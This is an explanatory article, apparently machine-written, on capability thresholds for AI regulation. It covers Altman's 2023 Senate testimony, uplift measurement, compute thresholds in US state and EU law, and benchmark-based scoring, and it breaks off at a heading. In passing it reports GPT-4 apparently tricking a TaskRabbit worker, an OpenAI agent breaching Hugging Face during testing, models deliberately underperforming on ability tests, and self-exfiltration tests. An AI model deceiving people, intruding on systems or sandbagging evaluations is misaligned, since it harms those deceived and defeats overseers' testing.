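# Capability thresholds for AI regulation: using persuasion, manipulation and help with biological design as cut-offs

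## What a capability threshold is and where the two proposals came from

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model comes under stricter rules or safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer may have to get a licence, run further tests or restrict who can use the model. AI companies have written such thresholds into their own safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025, and noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into law.

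Two abilities are repeatedly suggested as legal thresholds for AI: persuading or manipulating people, and helping someone create a new biological agent, such as a virus. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested both to the United States Senate on 16 May 2023.

### The hearing

The hearing took place before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, had already asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". When Senator John Kennedy questioned him, he proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before release, and audits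 by independent experts. The only test he described was whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

None of this settled which abilities would require a model to be licensed. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pointed out that any law would need a section defining what it regulates, and asked Altman to suggest a definition. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though it might not be the best, and the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred capability thresholds, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. He did not name the capabilities, referring only to a model that can do "X, Y, and Z" and leaving Congress to specify them.

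Ossoff asked Altman to specify the capability thresholds. Altman said he would rather follow up with the senator's office than answer off the cuff, but Ossoff told him to go ahead and opine, since he was not making law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), gives his answer. "In the spirit of just opining", Altman said a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence" what someone does or believes would be a good threshold, and "a model that could help create novel biological agents" would be a great one. He finished with "Things like that", and Ossoff moved on to policing and privacy. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript published the same day, differs from the official text of this answer only in minor details. The Washington Times (2023) described Altman as reluctant.

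So Altman offered the two thresholds as examples, under mild pressure and after asking for more time. The printed record contains no fuller version. It includes written questions to him from four senators, but none from Ossoff. When Kennedy asked in writing for a list of dangerous-capability tests, Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of its testing. The same answers, dated 22 June, do not discuss the two thresholds, and they list "precisely how to define such models" among the open questions.

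Altman chose his examples from dangers that people in the field had largely agreed on. Earlier in the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley had asked about campaigns or foreign governments using language models to steer voters, and Altman replied that the models' general ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his areas of greatest concern. OpenAI's outside testers had already probed GPT-4 for disinformation and for information about unconventional weapons. In the same month as the hearing, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. These included persuasion and manipulation, as well as weapons acquisition, for which the paper gave the example of assembling a biological weapon.

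The other witnesses did not all want a threshold based on ability. Christina Montgomery of IBM urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this would work for a general-purpose tool, because the same system that writes a joke can also write material for election fraud. Her objection is a large part of the case for regulating models by their abilities, since lawmakers would not have to anticipate each use and the rule could apply before anyone had misused the model. But someone would have to determine what the model can do, and how well.

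### The parts of a working rule

A phrase such as "a model that can persuade" is one part of a rule, and a regulator would need at least six other parts to apply it.

| Part | What it settles | What Altman supplied at the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What the model can do | Persuading, manipulating or influencing people; helping to create novel biological agents |
| Actor | Who uses the ability, and with what skill and money | Nothing |
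| Baseline | What that actor could do without the model | Nothing |
| Level | How far beyond the baseline is too far | Nothing beyond "can" and "could help" |
| Test | What evidence shows that a model has reached the level | Tests before release with required scores, but none for either ability |
| Decider | Who reads the evidence and rules on it | A new licensing agency, plus independent auditors |
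| Duty | What the developer must then do | Hold a licence that the agency can withdraw, and meet safety standards |

The gaps are in the middle of the table. The persuasion example sets no level, so read literally it covers any model that has ever changed anybody's mind. The Washington Times recalled an experiment in which GPT-4 appeared to have tricked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs platform, into solving a test designed to keep robots out. On that reading, GPT-4 already met the threshold before the hearing. Yet Altman told Hirono that he did not intend the licensing scheme for what models could do at the time. The word "help" makes the biological example similarly loose, since a model that explains a textbook chapter helps a little.

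**Uplift** is the usual way to fill in the level. It means how much better people do a task with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. Suppose 100 home cooks attempt a soufflé with a cookbook and 20 succeed, while another 100 have the cookbook and a chef on the telephone, and 50 succeed. The chef's uplift is 30 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, proposed the factor as the standard measure for harmful tasks:

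U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A value of 1 means the model adds nothing. They also want every experiment to include a third group in which the model works alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

A ratio and a difference can rank the same models in opposite orders. A model that raises success from 1% to 5% has a U of 5 and adds four percentage points, while one that raises it from 40% to 80% has a U of only 2 but adds forty. A legislator worried about the number of people who could succeed would care more about the second model, despite its lower ratio. The ratio also breaks down when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, which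 deserves the highest scrutiny. That is reasonable if the baseline ability really is zero, but a small experiment may show no successes even when it isn't. If twenty people each have a 5% chance of success, there is about a 36% chance that none of them will succeed.

The calculation depends on the **baseline**, which is what people are assumed to have without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues give their comparison group web search and other common tools. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Bengio and colleagues define a related term, marginal risk, as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Different baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Each new release may add only a little risk compared with last year's models, so the total can keep growing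 without any release crossing the threshold. A baseline without AI includes the increases from earlier models.

A **threat model** describes a path from a model's ability, through a particular kind of actor, to a particular harm. A householder worried about burglary might have a rough one in mind: a thief sees the holiday photographs online, knows that the house is empty, and comes in through the back window. Writing down the path shows which step a new tool would make easier and which steps it would not affect. If an attack has four independent steps that each succeed one time in ten, the whole attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A model that raises the success rate of one step to five in ten raises that of the whole attack to five in 10,000. But if nobody can complete one of the other steps, the attack still fails every time.

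Companies have sometimes set thresholds without explaining how the capability would lead to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which concerns material uplift beyond existing tools "such as internet search". Although this threshold includes an ability and a baseline, the review gave the developer 10% for its published risk models because the developer had not set out the steps from uplift to harm.

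In **red-teaming**, experts deliberately try to get harmful help or behaviour from a model. This shows whether the model can be made to produce something harmful, but not how much more harm a person could do with it than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming tends to stop as soon as the model produces something harmful, and that reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using an ordinary web search.

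**Elicitation** is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Safeguards often keep them from seeing this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends giving testers a version of the model that answers without being tricked, and letting them fine-tune it (train it further) to remove its safety filters or add specialist knowledge.

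### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what is likely to happen

A model's ability, its tendency to use that ability, and the resulting risk are separate facts, and a single test result rarely establishes all three. Shevlane and colleagues would have developers test separately whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it has the propensity to do so. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. They note that it depends on factors outside the model, including how many malicious actors there are, how competent they are, and how well prepared society is.

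Suppose a developer releases the same model in two ways. In the first, the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the model work, on its own computers, and users reach the model through a website. The model refuses dangerous requests, and the developer watches for misuse and closes accounts. OpenAI ran GPT-4 roughly like this in 2023. Altman's written testimony describes monitoring of the service and reports that the model refused disallowed requests more than 99% of the time. That percentage measures the model's tendency to refuse and doesn't show what it could have done in the remaining cases, or with its refusals removed.

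Now suppose the developer also publishes the weights for anyone to download. Publishing them does not itself change the model's ability or its tendency to refuse. But anyone with modest skill can now train the refusals away while leaving the ability intact, or train the model on specialist material, which may also increase its ability. No one is watching for misuse, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The release has therefore increased the risk, possibly by a great deal.

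A capability threshold treats the two releases alike, which seems right for deciding whether the model has crossed the line. If testers measured the website version with its refusals switched on, the model would fall below the threshold, then cross it on the day someone published or stole the weights. It is sounder to measure the ability with safeguards off and consider the safeguards afterwards, when a regulator decides what the developer must do. Under Shevlane and colleagues' similar rule of thumb, a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself.

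That assumption ignores likelihood. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds based only on what a model might make possible can be too strict, since criminals may never get access to the model, or defences may improve. In principle they would prefer to limit risk directly, as aviation does. Under American guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. But they do not think anyone can yet estimate AI risks well enough to regulate that way. They advise deciding how much risk is acceptable, using threat models to work out which abilities would push risk above that level, and then basing day-to-day decisions on those abilities.

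The distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do matters differently for Altman's two examples. With biological agents, the usual worry is that someone will ask a model for help, which it either gives or refuses. Persuasion doesn't require such a request. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, warned that chatbots might shift people's opinions without anyone intending it, through biases in their training data. In that case the problem is mostly the model's tendency, which a test of how well it can persuade on request would miss. Ossoff raised a version of this issue when he asked Altman whether the law should forbid an ability in itself or only its use, and Altman answered that there should be limits on both.

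The remaining steps in writing such a rule usually come in the same order. The drafter first has to choose what to base the threshold on, since training compute or a general benchmark score may be easier to apply than a specific ability. The drafter then has to word the threshold and decide how to measure it, separately for biological help and for persuasion, because they require different actors, baselines and experiments. Someone must then decide, usually on incomplete evidence, whether a given model has crossed the threshold. Finally, a legislature has to attach duties to that decision and keep the threshold current as models and ordinary tools improve.

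## Choosing what the rule should count

Altman told Ossoff at the hearing that computing power would be the easiest basis for a threshold, but that capability would be a more accurate one. Six days later, he and others at OpenAI published a proposal that kept both options open by referring to a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" (quoted in Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

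Legislators have mostly chosen to count the computation used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and all three laws use this measure to define which models they cover, rather than either of Altman's two capability thresholds.

### The candidates

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 10,000 of these chips for a year.

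A developer can work out the figure before training begins. For a language model, engineers commonly use this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters (the model's weights) on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words in the training text) takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Outsiders can also check this figure, because the company that rents out the chips can see how much they ran without seeing the model's design or data. Cheating is hard because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

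However, compute is a weak indicator of harm. Heim and Koessler describe three links between them. More compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting text), lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. None of these links is exact, and the errors accumulate. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, with independent errors, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

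**Revenue** is easier still to establish, since auditors and tax authorities already check it. But while it indicates which companies can afford to comply, it is almost no guide to what their models can do. A new laboratory that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing could train a model as capable as any of its rivals'.

Revenue from the model itself is a worse trigger, because a model earns nothing until it is released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill covering systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released and that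 therefore had no revenue.

**A dangerous ability** is closer to what legislators worry about, but it can't be measured until there is a model to test. It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Heim and Koessler also think ability tests are fairly easy to get round. A developer can choose which tests to run, or design a model to score badly on them while keeping the ability, and a model might deliberately underperform.

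**An estimate of risk** would be the best measure if anyone could make a reliable one. Heim and Koessler give risk estimates their top rating for closeness to risk and their bottom rating for ease of measurement. With so little historical data, the estimates depend on expert judgement about scenarios that have never happened.

| Trigger | When a developer can know it | Who can verify it | How easy it is to avoid | How closely it tracks harm |
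|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Chip providers and regulators, without seeing the model | Hard with existing methods | Loosely |
| Developer's revenue | At the end of each year | Auditors and tax authorities | Hard, though a new company may have none | Barely |
| Spending on training | Roughly, before training | Auditors, once they agree on how to price the chips | Some room in discounts and in-house chips | Loosely |
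| Dangerous ability | Once there is a model to test | Experts with good access to the model | Fairly easy if the developer chooses the tests | More closely |
| Estimate of risk | Before training, in principle | Experts who can challenge the assumptions | Possible, by changing the assumptions | Most closely, if it is right |

Unlike legislators, AI companies have mostly chosen to base their thresholds on ability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes ability as the most common kind of threshold in company safety policies. It presents ability as a compromise between compute, which is too crude, and risk, which is too hard to estimate.

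The difference makes sense because a company writing its own policy already knows that the policy applies to it and has the model available, while a legislature has to tell thousands of developers whether a law covers them, preferably before they spend the money. California wrote this preference into SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The department must consider how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how simple that question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three. The list does not include how closely a definition tracks danger, although the department must make sure that definitions reflect the scientific literature.

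### How 10^26 became the American line

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more operations than that, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but state legislators had already begun to copy the 10^26 figure.

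No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Biden signed the executive order. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado says the resulting definitions have no strong technical basis, and identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to cross the threshold. She is right that nobody derived 10^26 from a level of danger. It was simply larger than anything that existed in 2023. Heim and Koessler consider it defensible to set a threshold above existing models if a regulator thinks those models are safe enough and wants to examine the next ones. The number then needs a new justification once the next models arrive.

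California first tried to use a compute threshold in SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute figure.

| Measure | Models covered | Developers under the stricter rules | Status in early December 2026 |
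|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Signed 29 September 2025; in force |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute; also distilled models | Over $100 million spent in total on compute for frontier models | Signed 19 December 2025; since amended |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Amendment signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
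| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Over 10^26 FLOP, from developers with revenue above $50 million | Revenue above $500 million | Published 4 June 2026; its sponsors then split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $50 million plus $1 billion in specified spending; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | Introduced 23 July 2026; not passed |

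California's SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only the original run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest general case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune so often that they would constantly have to recalculate the total. This advice holds only while the later stages stay small, and SB 53's definition works better if they grow.

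New York's law changed most. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, it originally defined a large developer as one with more than $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendments replaced this test with California's revenue figure. Maldonado adds that they removed the $100 million floor for individual models and the coverage of distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model.

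The dollar floor would have raised New York's threshold automatically as computation got cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million floor. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years, and the effective threshold would have doubled at the same rate. They call their rental price optimistic, so the true cost may have been higher and the floor may have mattered less at first. Removing the floor lowered the threshold slightly and fixed it at 10^26 operations.

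Illinois then adopted definitions that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "materially identical" to those of the other two states.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan kept the 10^26 threshold in their draft Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that they also exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from the frontier rules, which no state does. Their frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, a developer must meet both a revenue condition and a spending condition to fall into the Act's higher tiers. The $2 billion laboratory with no sales still wouldn't fall into one.

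Trahan outlined changes on 19 November that would let more protective state laws survive. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the revised text had not appeared by 29 November. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Compute as a first filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds think that compute measures danger. Pistillo and colleagues want the threshold to act as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler match the strictness of a duty to the quality of the evidence behind it. A developer whose model crosses a crude threshold should face cheap duties that a regulator can later lift, such as notifying the government and testing the model. Expensive safeguards should depend on better evidence, which for now means tests of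 the model's abilities.

A full two-stage rule would work like this:

1. Before training, the developer estimates the compute. If it is above the line, the developer notifies the regulator and protects the weights against theft.
2. Once there is a model to test, experts measure the specified abilities with the model's safeguards off.
3. The results decide the lasting duties. A model that crosses an ability threshold needs stronger safeguards, while the developer of one that falls well short can drop the precautions.

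European law already treats online platforms in a similar way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it poses to society. The threshold helps regulators decide where to look first, though harm doesn't start at exactly that size.

The filter's main benefit is that it reduces testing. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, and ten of them have a dangerous ability. Thirty models are above the compute line, including eight of the dangerous ones. Testing those thirty would find the eight, but finding the other two would take up to 970 more tests, nearly all of them on harmless models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, warns that testing every new model would put many start-ups out of business and leave the market to the largest companies. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on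 what each one costs and how much damage the two missed models could do. They may well be worthwhile if the test is cheap and automated, but that is less likely if it is a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

The state laws contain the first stage and only part of the second. Large developers in California must define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as the legislature set none. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic information about a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but need not report any assessment of catastrophic risk. Compute and revenue therefore determine who has duties, and each company decides what level of capability calls for stronger safeguards.

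### What wears the filter down

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose they halve the amount needed every year. An ability that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today would fall to the 10^26 threshold next year and to little more than 10^25 in four years. If a regulator kept lowering the threshold to follow the ability, the rule would come to cover university groups and small companies, because chips are also getting cheaper. At the pace Heim and Koessler cite, the $70 million run of 2024 would cost about $9 million by late 2030.

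The number of models above the existing line is rising anyway. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted only a handful in 2026. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, that roughly 30 notable models will be above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She objects that a line meant for a handful of systems will catch a couple of hundred. Her objection is weaker than it sounds because one company may release many of those models and the revenue condition spares small developers from the heavier duties, but someone would still have to pay for 200 sets of tests.

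Transformer proposes raising the compute threshold whenever the latest generation of models proves harmless. But once testers find a dangerous ability at some level of compute, raising the threshold above that level would exempt later models that are just as capable. A regulator can keep the threshold near the largest models to catch the first appearance of an ability, but would have to lower it to cover every model that has the ability.

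Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and Maldonado notes that much of their computation therefore takes place after training. A user can also have a model try many times. If each attempt at a task has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success, although someone still has to recognise it. The training compute, and therefore the legal figure, is the same after one attempt or 100.

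Heim and Koessler account for improvements made to a model after its training run. They cite estimates that these can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for this. American legislators did not do so. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, ten times lower than the American threshold, but it chose that figure to cover the leading models of the time.

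### A small model that slips through

Suppose a large company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute filter selects the model for testing, and testers find that it gives dangerous help with biology. Under a two-stage rule, the company must watch for misuse, guard the weights and make the model refuse such requests.

A start-up with twelve employees pays to use this model through its website. Over several months it collects two million worked answers to questions in science and engineering, about 10 billion tokens in all. None of the questions is dangerous, so the model answers them all. The start-up downloads a free model with 8 billion parameters, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and trains it further on the answers, a technique called distillation. The extra training takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original amount. The start-up then publishes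 the new model's weights.

The finished model took less than 1% of the compute that would bring it under the state laws. Adding the compute used to generate the answers with the large model would barely change the total. On a plain reading of SB 53, the 3 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the large model does not count either, because California adds up the original training and later changes to "a preceding foundation model", and the start-up changed the small model. If it had fine-tuned the large model instead, the original 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have counted. That compute would probably also count if the start-up had pruned the large model, which means shrinking it by removing some of its weights. Maldonado groups pruning with distillation as ways to get high ability without a large training run, but California's definition seems to treat them differently.

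Nobody has to test the start-up's model, so the second stage never begins. The model may have picked up only the large model's style of explanation, or it may now be good enough at solving laboratory problems to help someone who removes its refusals. Without a test, nobody can tell. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary. For now, the law's incident-reporting rules do not cover the start-up. The law encourages developers to report serious safety incidents involving models below the line, but only if they have also trained, or begun to train, a model above it.

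New York's original wording covered distilled models, but its main duties fell on developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, so they would not have applied to this start-up, which has spent almost nothing. A regulator could put a duty on the large company, which knows who bought 10 billion tokens of answers and could investigate unusually large purchases. That would not help if the large model's weights were already public, because the start-up could then generate the answers on its own computers.

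Some versions of SB 1047 also covered any model whose abilities matched those of models above the compute line. Transformer calls that clause "a bit of a fudge", but says a fast-moving industry may need one. The clause is also circular, since the start-up would have to test its model to find out whether testing was required. A preliminary test that takes little work would avoid this problem. Developers routinely run their models on standard sets of questions, and an unusually high score for a model of 8 billion parameters would be a reason to look more closely, however little compute was used to train it.

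## Setting the line by general benchmark scores

The EU AI Act allows a threshold based on general test scores as well as training compute. It puts stricter duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators may assess using benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

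### How the European definition works

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities equal or surpass those recorded in "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition doesn't specify any task, so the threshold depends on whatever the leading models can do.

Legislators also wanted a rule that developers could apply at once, so Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. This total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. *Recital 111* describes compute as one approximation of ability and says the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

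Under Article 52, a developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, number of users, and types of inputs and outputs, such as biological sequences. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

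None of this specifies which benchmarks count or how well a model has to do on them. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, asked outside experts for a method and published their answer in 2025 as advice, not as the Commission's position.

### The proposed score

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmark results into one number, using weights chosen by principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. For example, if a school has marks for 33 pupils in four subjects, pupils who do well in one subject usually do well in the others, so a single number can describe much of the difference between them. Principal component analysis finds the weighting of the four marks that spreads the pupils' totals as widely as possible, while holding the overall size of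 the weights fixed. The resulting total is the first component. A second component describes as much as it can of the remaining differences, such as whether pupils are better at mathematics or languages.

The "pupils" here were 33 language models, and the subjects were four public benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
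- MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.

Hobbhahn and colleagues first subtracted the average result on each benchmark and divided by the spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results would not dominate. The first component then accounted for 69% of the variation between models, and they interpret it as general capability. The second accounted for 18% and the third for 6%. Converted back to ordinary benchmark results between 0 and 1, the first component gives this formula:

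score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The constant at the end makes the average model in the sample score zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results varied least on it, so each percentage point counts for more. After adjusting for these differences in spread, the four benchmarks have almost equal weight.

The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. For illustration, the study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Two invented models show how the sum works:

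| Benchmark | Multiplier | Model A's result | Adds | Model B's result | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 1.72 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.42 | 1.37 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 | 0.85 | 1.68 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| **Score** | | | **1.37 (inside)** | | **0.67 (outside)** |

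Scoring ten percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond would take Model B just over the line, while scoring ten points higher on HumanEval would leave its score at 0.87. Because the score is an average, strength in one subject can make up for weakness in another.

Most models would not have to take every test. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would take no further tests. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass both steps would take the remaining benchmarks, which would include HumanEval and parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench. The last two test whether a model can repair real software and do machine-learning engineering. They cost the most to run, and the worked formula leaves them out. Model B clears all three cut-offs, so it would have to take the full set before the regulator could exempt it. The percentages are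 only illustrative.

If the scores are right, the compute presumption alone can include a weaker model and miss a stronger one, as two models in the sample show. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, took roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than three times the European line, but scored only 0.52. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters and about 18 trillion tokens, took roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the line, but scored 1.11.

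### How far to trust a score near the line

Some of the study's scores are wrong. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest openly available reasoning models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It scored about 50% on MMLU-Pro, so the tiered procedure would have cleared it at the first step. The researchers acknowledged the error and called their trial a proof of concept. A regulator that relied on a developer's own tests might not notice a similar error.

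When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to every result, about 96% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. Dropping any one of the four benchmarks made about as little difference. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, which is fair for ranking the whole field, but a small error can still move a model near a legal threshold across it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and four more correct answers among the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it over the line. A regulator using this score would need to repeat the tests for close cases or count models just below the line as over it.

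A developer might also want a low score. The study has several answers to this:

- Developers advertise their models with these same benchmarks, so a poor result would cost them customers.
- The regulator would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the result, and would look for signs of it through statistical checks and whistleblowers.
- The regulator would specify exactly how to run each test, and could keep some questions secret.
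- If the regulator got a much better result using the developer's stated method, the regulator's result would count.

The first answer works for a product on sale but does little for a model that a company uses only internally, because no customer sees the score. Secret questions and repeat testing would help with such a model, if the regulator can get access to it.

### Moving the line as models improve

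The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so the line has to rise as those improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. They chose GPT-4o as the reference based on the models of February 2025, but by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. Using an early version of o1, which scored 2.79 in their sample, would reduce the number of models on or above the line from nine to two and exclude GPT-4o.

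A relative line, like a rising compute line, can cover models with new abilities, but it stops covering older models that still have them. It therefore suits Altman's two examples poorly, because a model that can help someone make a virus can still do so after its rivals overtake it.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The study would treat a benchmark as saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models, when the top three score within one percentage point of the highest possible result. The regulator could lower that ceiling to allow for faulty questions. In 2025 the study described HumanEval as possibly saturated and MMLU-Pro as close to it, with room left for higher scores on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. As of December 2026, none of the four usefully separates the leading models, which had passed 90% on GPQA-diamond by the end of 2025. SWE-bench Verified is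 no longer useful either, as OpenAI said in February 2026, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90. The formula could still separate models around GPT-4o's level, so saturation would matter little for a line fixed at 0.99. But the Act's comparison with the best models needs harder tests, because the leading models now have similar scores near the top of the scale.

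One alternative to a fixed set of benchmarks is a general score that can take in new ones. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so it publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it first built from nearly 40 benchmarks. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on the same scale. New benchmarks can then replace old ones without restarting the scale.

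### Models that are dangerous in one field

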